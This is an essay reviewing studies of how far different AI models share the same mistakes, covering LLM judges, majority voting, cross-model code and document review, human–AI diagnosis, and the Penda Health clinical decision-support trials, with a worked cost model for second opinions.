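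Excluding models from the judge's own family doesn't remove the bias. Among equally accurate models, all nine judges gave higher scores to models that answered more like the judge, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Goel and colleagues note that this is a correlation. Proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

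### Current models

Both 2025 studies cover older models, such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini, but studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which of two answers was better. These three models come from different companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from a standard test called RewardBench, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Any two of them were wrong together about 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been, which works out to about 19 of the 400 pairs instead of two or three.

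Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of judges:

**Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).**

For three judges at ρ = 0.56, this gives 1.41. The figure describes how precisely the group's average error rate can be estimated, not how often its majority vote is right. Ignoring this figure can mislead researchers who compare two AI systems. When Hossain and colleagues ran such comparisons with ten smaller judges, in up to 28% of them one system looked significantly better only if every vote was counted as separate evidence.

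Part of the 0.56 correlation may come from wrong reference answers in RewardBench. Suppose that 5% of the reference answers were wrong, and that the judges otherwise erred independently on 3% of pairs. The judges would then all appear to be wrong on the same mislabelled pairs, and the measured correlation would be 0.59. With 2.5% wrong labels and 6% independent errors, it would be 0.25. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed. But they did this with the ten smaller judges, which were wrong more than a third of the time, and a few wrong labels affect the correlation much more when judges are nearly always right.

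A weaker but more independent judge would catch slightly more of a strong judge's mistakes than a second strong judge would, but someone would have to sort through about three times as many disagreements to find them. The errors of the six most capable judges in the study (the three above and three versions of Google's Gemini) had an average correlation of 0.44 with each other, but only 0.07 with the errors of five small models. The strong judges were wrong on about 11% of pairs and the small ones on about 34%. In 100 cases, a second strong judge would disagree with the first about 11 times and be right in five or six of those. A small judge would disagree about 35 times and be right in about six.

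Tieman and Markou looked for a better way to choose the second model. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. To estimate how much structure two models' writing shared, they measured how much one model's text helped a compression program shrink the other's. After they removed the effect of simple letter frequencies, pairs that shared less structure made fewer of the same mistakes on ten separate tests. Their corrected measure of shared wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning made no difference. The compression measure could be useful to someone who can't see how a model was trained, though Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a joint answer.

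### Answers without options

Models may choose the same wrong answer on a multiple-choice test because of how the options were written. A few studies avoid this by asking for a number instead.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors. At that correlation, 30 models are equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than between families. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the average error per question by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key are not the main cause of the shared errors here.

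Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Asking a different model therefore gives a better second opinion than asking the same one again, though the improvement is smaller than a user might hope.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. I am cautious about this comparison because errors can be correlated even when nobody has made a mistake. Two perfect forecasters would both give heads a 50% chance before a coin toss and be off by the same amount afterwards, so their errors would be perfectly correlated. Some of the correlation between the three models must be of this kind, and a fair comparison would require human forecasters to answer the same questions.

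Long written answers are harder to compare than short ones, because two of them can share one mistake and differ in everything else. There are fewer measurements of shared mistakes in long answers, and somebody must decide which answers count as the same before taking a vote.

### Does voting help?

A user with several models can take the majority's answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tried this with 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time, and three others also did better than the majority answer.

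The average model was right about 75% of the time. If 15 such models had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right on about 98% of questions, but their shared errors removed most of that gain. The models also differed greatly in skill, so several weak ones could outvote the few that answered correctly.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is almost no evidence of what the models know. With four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the group as a whole "knows" the answer.

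The study also reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on Helm. If it is the share of mistaken models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model got wrong would count as 100%.

Voting does better in some other studies.

| Test | Best single model | Vote |
|---|---|---|
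| Colombian law, all 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Medical questions, all 12 models | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| The same medical questions, best four of the 12 | 88.3% | 89.4% |
| Other medical questions, three small models | 77.7% | 78.9% |
| Bioengineering, best five models | 90.0% | 92.5% |

The first set of medical results comes from *From Small to Large* (2026), the second from *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), and the bioengineering results from *BioEVAL* (2026). The researchers picked the best four and the best five models after seeing the scores, so these are not realistic choices. With 495 ways to choose four models from 12, the luckiest committee will look good even if voting is useless. *BioEVAL* describes its gain of about nine questions out of 359 as an upper bound.

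Comparing the vote with the best single model is somewhat unfair to voting, because that model is easier to identify once the results are in. A user who doesn't know which model is best for Colombian law would do better to follow the vote than to pick one of the 15 models at random, since the vote beat 11 of them. But a small set of questions with known answers would usually show which models are strong, and would cost less than asking all 15 every time.

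*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments, the errors of different models were weakly enough correlated for voting to work. The paper also relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a large enough committee is almost always right if each member is right more than half the time and the members' errors are independent. But at the error correlations in most of the studies above, adding members soon stops helping.

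Voting helped little even with Hossain and colleagues' three strong judges. Their vote was right on 93.3% of the RewardBench pairs, about the same as the best judge alone. On 300 pairs about the safety of answers, the three judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding eight more judges raised the effective number of judges on RewardBench from 1.41 to 3.83, but the vote's accuracy fell to 91.5% because five of the eight were weak.

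Voting also costs more. In *From Small to Large*, polling all 12 models cost 10.2 times as much as using only the best one. The paper suggests consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain. This saves money but misses confident mistakes, which may be the ones that models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong, and where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. With so few questions this is only a hint, but in such cases a second model would not have been consulted, and consulting it would not have revealed the mistake.

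## A second AI as reviewer

An AI model reviewing finished work only has to find what is wrong with it, rather than produce the answer itself as it would on a test question. Developers now use AI models as reviewers, and the obvious way to get a second opinion is cross-model review, in which a different model reviews the first one's output. OpenAI has released a plugin that lets users of Claude Code, Anthropic's competing programming tool, ask OpenAI's Codex to check the code.

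### Thirty artifacts and 150 planted errors

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested cross-model review on 30 artifacts: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. The reviewers were Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song compared ten kinds of review and ran each three times per artifact, for a total of 900 sessions. A program matched the problems each reviewer reported against the list of planted errors.

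The table shows six of the ten kinds. Its GPT and Gemini reviewers received only the finished work, without the request that produced it. F1 is a combined score that is high only when a reviewer finds many of the errors and raises few false alarms.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
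| Claude, in a new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, in the conversation where it wrote the work | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Claude, reviewing again in that conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Only the last row differs significantly from Claude in a new session. Asking for another look in the same conversation made the review worse. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), the source of the Claude sessions, had already reported this. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over Claude in a new session could be due to chance. Gemini Flash, the weak outside reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

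One Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors. A second Claude session found 8 more, for a total of 64 (42.7%). When GPT-5.4 was the second reviewer instead, it found 29 more, for a total of 85 (56.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). A third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only two more errors.

GPT-5.4 was the best single reviewer, so this result is weaker evidence for asking a different model than it looks. In the artifacts where both sessions worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors (52.4%), and Claude plus GPT-5.4 found 82. The 4.1-point gap could easily be chance (interval −2.1 to 10.3). So perhaps 10 of the 14 points came from using a better reviewer, and the experiment can't establish that the rest came from using a different one.

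Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common. They had 65, which gives an error correlation of 0.31. That is well below the 0.56 between strong models judging pairs of answers, partly because a single review is erratic. In three runs over the same artifacts, Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and misses that are partly due to chance will not closely match another reviewer's.

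All six kinds of cross-model review beat all four kinds of Claude review on the tutorials, but Claude in a new session did best on the programs. Song used only ten artifacts of each type and did not test these differences for significance.

An outside model also has its own gaps in knowledge. About 9% of the false alarms from GPT and Gemini appeared to come from such gaps, and most of those were objections that a tool or feature mentioned in the work did not exist. Song sorted the false alarms by keyword and did not check the sorting by hand.

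### How much weight the experiment can bear

The study is a single-author preprint, and Song is open about its weaknesses. The 360 Claude sessions have no raw output to check the results against. Song excluded one run because 92% of its error descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The main comparison depends on the remaining Claude records, which are unverified.

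The headline result came from one of the luckiest pairs of runs. Across all pairs, a Claude review plus a GPT-5.4 review found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The ranges don't overlap, which is reassuring, but the pairs reuse the same few runs, so they aren't independent.

The matching program may have favoured GPT-5.4. It relied partly on Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some of what Claude found. It could also credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the error. GPT-5.4 ran inside a program that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. GPT-5.4 may therefore have had access to the answer file, though none of its findings mention it.

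Song then tried the comparison on ReaLMistake, a public collection of answers by two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 2. About 650 of the answers contained errors. Reviews by two different models found 0.5 percentage points more of these than two reviews by the same model, with a confidence interval of −1.2 to 2.2. This neither confirms nor contradicts the main result, since the models and the task were so different.

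### Planted errors and a model's own errors

The planted errors may also lead the experiment to understate the benefit of a different reviewer. The main reason to distrust a model reviewing its own work is that it may repeat the reasoning that led to the mistake. Claude put these errors in on purpose, in separate sessions, so it didn't believe they were correct.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real mistakes. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had given them. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for some models being lenient and some mistakes being hard to spot. Hiding the author is not enough, since the reviewer finds its own wrong answer plausible for the same reasons it gave that answer.

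*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models repeated checks by an AI reviewer. An answer is released only if it passes every check, and each wrong answer has its own chance of passing a check. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers. Eighty of them have a 30% chance of passing each time they are checked. The other 20 fall in the reviewer's blind spots, so it always accepts them.

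| Number of checks | Wrong answers that get through | If every check were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 27 | 19 |
| 3 | 22 | 9 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 |

More checks by the same reviewer soon stop helping, because at least 20 wrong answers always get through. The mathematics is the same as for Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs, with blind spots in place of the inputs that every programmer gets wrong. If an equally good model that shared only half of the blind spots did the second check, about 22 wrong answers would get through both checks instead of 27. The paper concludes that anyone measuring a reviewer should use the errors of the model it will review. Planted errors or mistakes from another source can make a reviewer look much better than it is.

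The same model can still be useful as a reviewer if it does something new. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including concentrating on one claim, comparing attempts that disagree, or looking up a source and redoing a calculation. The model had the same tools when it wrote the answer, but the review directs them at a particular claim. This is diagnostic effort in the earlier sense, since the same mechanic learns more from a second look at the dismantled cooler than from a second glance at the puddle.

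A reviewer's accuracy seems to matter more than its being a different model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used a second model's response to an answer as a sign of whether the answer was right, and compared this with the first model's uncertainty. One set of results covered six pairs of small models of similar size. The second model's response was the better sign in the three pairs where that model was at least 21 points more accurate than the first. The first model's uncertainty was better in the other three, where the gap was 8 points or less.

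*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring ρ between a model and its reviewer, and measuring it again whenever a company updates either. It also points out that every reviewer checks the work against the same specification, so adding reviewers won't help if the specification is wrong.

Reviewers can also damage good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to overcorrect when they judge whether a program meets its requirements. Counting the errors a reviewer finds does not measure this damage. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), in which Claude and Codex review each other's programs, instead measures whether the final program is more correct than the draft. It also counts separately the programs the reviewer fixed and the ones it broke.

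### Physicians and models on the same cases

People and models learn in different ways, so a person and a model may share fewer errors than two models do. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 diagnoses, each a single answer or a ranked list. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave their five most likely diagnoses for every case.

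A computer then merged the lists. Each diagnosis received 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, with more weight for more accurate sources. For example, if a physician lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, and an equally weighted model lists the clot first and heart failure second, the clot scores 1.5, pneumonia 1 and heart failure 0.5. The merged diagnosis is therefore the clot.

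This method can improve the answer without a third opinion or a further test, which two equally good experts can't do on a yes/no question. There are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so two answers rarely match unless both are right.

Adding a model to one physician or to a group of physicians improved their accuracy. Either of the two best models improved a group's accuracy more than another physician did. Adding a physician also improved the models' accuracy, although most models were more accurate than the average physician. As in the multiple-choice tests, models often gave the same wrong answers as each other, much more often than they gave the same wrong answers as physicians.

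| | Best-performing model | Worst-performing model |
|---|---|---|
| Model left out the correct diagnosis | 34% | 54% |
| Physician left it out | 49% | 49% |
| Both left it out (calculated) | about 24% | about 34% |
| Both would leave it out if independent | 17% | 26% |

These figures give an error correlation of about 0.3 in both columns. When a model missed the diagnosis altogether, a single physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians did so 55% to 65% of the time.

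The gain in a real clinic would probably be smaller. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, and physicians missed the diagnosis in about half of them, far more often than in ordinary practice. A model that always lists five diagnoses also has more chances to include the right one than a physician who lists one. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so current ones would probably miss fewer cases. These data can't show whether physicians also miss the cases that current models still miss.

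The computer combined the lists in that study, so no physician had to decide whether to believe a model. Physicians made that decision themselves in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026). After seeing the AI's advice, each physician corrected between 35% and 47% of the diagnoses they had first got wrong, but physicians also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

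### An AI that checks clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. In 2025 Penda gave half of the clinical officers a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the patient's record as the clinician types. A green mark means no concern and a yellow one means advice is available. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but may ignore the advice.

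*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians who did or did not have the tool. Penda randomly chose which clinicians in each clinic got it. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The published figures imply that about 35% of visits had a diagnostic error without the tool and 29% with it.

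When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only weakly on whether the diagnosis was wrong (kappa 0.23). OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

How Penda introduced the tool made a large difference. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many visits with an unresolved red alert as colleagues whose alerts the system recorded but did not show. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed each of them how they compared with their peers. Their share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. The fall in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% afterwards.

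Clinicians with the tool also made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the group without the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes. The drop could also be a sentinel effect, since these clinicians knew that Penda was counting their red alerts.

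The tool also missed many errors. Where its final check of the diagnosis was green, the physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits. Where it was red, they found one in 46.2%, so the colours were informative but far from conclusive.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

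The adjustment reverses the direction of the result, presumably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At another, the numbers were 24 and 329. The trial therefore shows no clear benefit for patients, and its estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Expert reviewers examined 2,000 visits and rated the care itself as better with the AI tool. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 70% higher. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre, put this result in the headline of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

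Better decisions may not show up in two weeks of follow-up, because most patients recover from a cough or a fever whatever the clinician does. The tool can also catch conditions whose effects take much longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Kenyan clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her identify signs of a heart defect in an infant. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. A specialist confirmed the defect. If she had sent the child home, the trial's 14-day measure might well have recorded no failure.

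Clinicians often did not follow good advice. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was justified in just 28.4%. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain the weaker result.

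### What a check is worth

Suppose an expert answers a yes/no question and is wrong in 5% of cases, and each error costs 10,000. The expected loss is 500 per case. A second expert with the same error rate can prevent a loss only where the first is wrong and the second is right, so the most the second can save is

**Saving = 10,000 × e(1 − e)(1 − ρ) = 475 × (1 − ρ).**

This is 475 per case if errors are independent and 190 if they have a correlation of 0.6, which is close to the figure for strong AI judges.

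The saving is a maximum because it assumes that someone settles every disagreement correctly. Suppose the second opinion costs 100 and settling a disagreement costs 500. Half of the disagreements are false alarms, in which the first expert was right, and each of these also costs 500 to settle.

| Error correlation | Most the check can save | Disagreements per 100 cases | Net value if all are settled correctly | Net value if 90% are |
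|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 475 | 9.5 | 328 | 233 |
| 0.3 | 333 | 6.7 | 199 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 190 | 3.8 | 71 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 95 | 1.9 | −15 | −34 |

The last column is lower because a wrong settlement either leaves an error uncorrected or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. At ρ = 0.6, settling only 90% of disagreements correctly reduces the saving from 190 to 152.

An AI reviewer costs almost nothing to run; running the model cost Penda about $0.04 per patient. By the table's figures, a free check would be worth having at any correlation below 1 if all disagreements were settled correctly. But an AI reviewer may raise many more false alarms than an equally good expert. If it catches 38% of the errors, as the second expert does at ρ = 0.6, but also flags 20% of correct answers, settling those false alarms costs 95 per case, half of what catching the errors saves. If it flags 40% of correct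 answers, the check loses money.

The saving also depends on people acting on the warnings. If the first expert ignores half of the correct warnings, the saving falls from 190 to 95. The calculation also leaves out deterrence, which would add to the saving. If an expert who expects a check makes errors in 4% of cases instead of 5%, that alone saves 100 per case. An AI model's first draft would normally be the same whether or not another model reviews it, so this benefit probably applies only when a person is being checked.

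In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 reported roughly seven problems per artifact. About two were planted errors, one of which Claude had missed. Someone would therefore have to check seven findings to find one new error, which is well worth it if an error costs 10,000. But each artifact contained five planted errors, and ordinary work may contain fewer. With one error per artifact and the same number of false alarms, someone would have to check about 29 findings for each new error.
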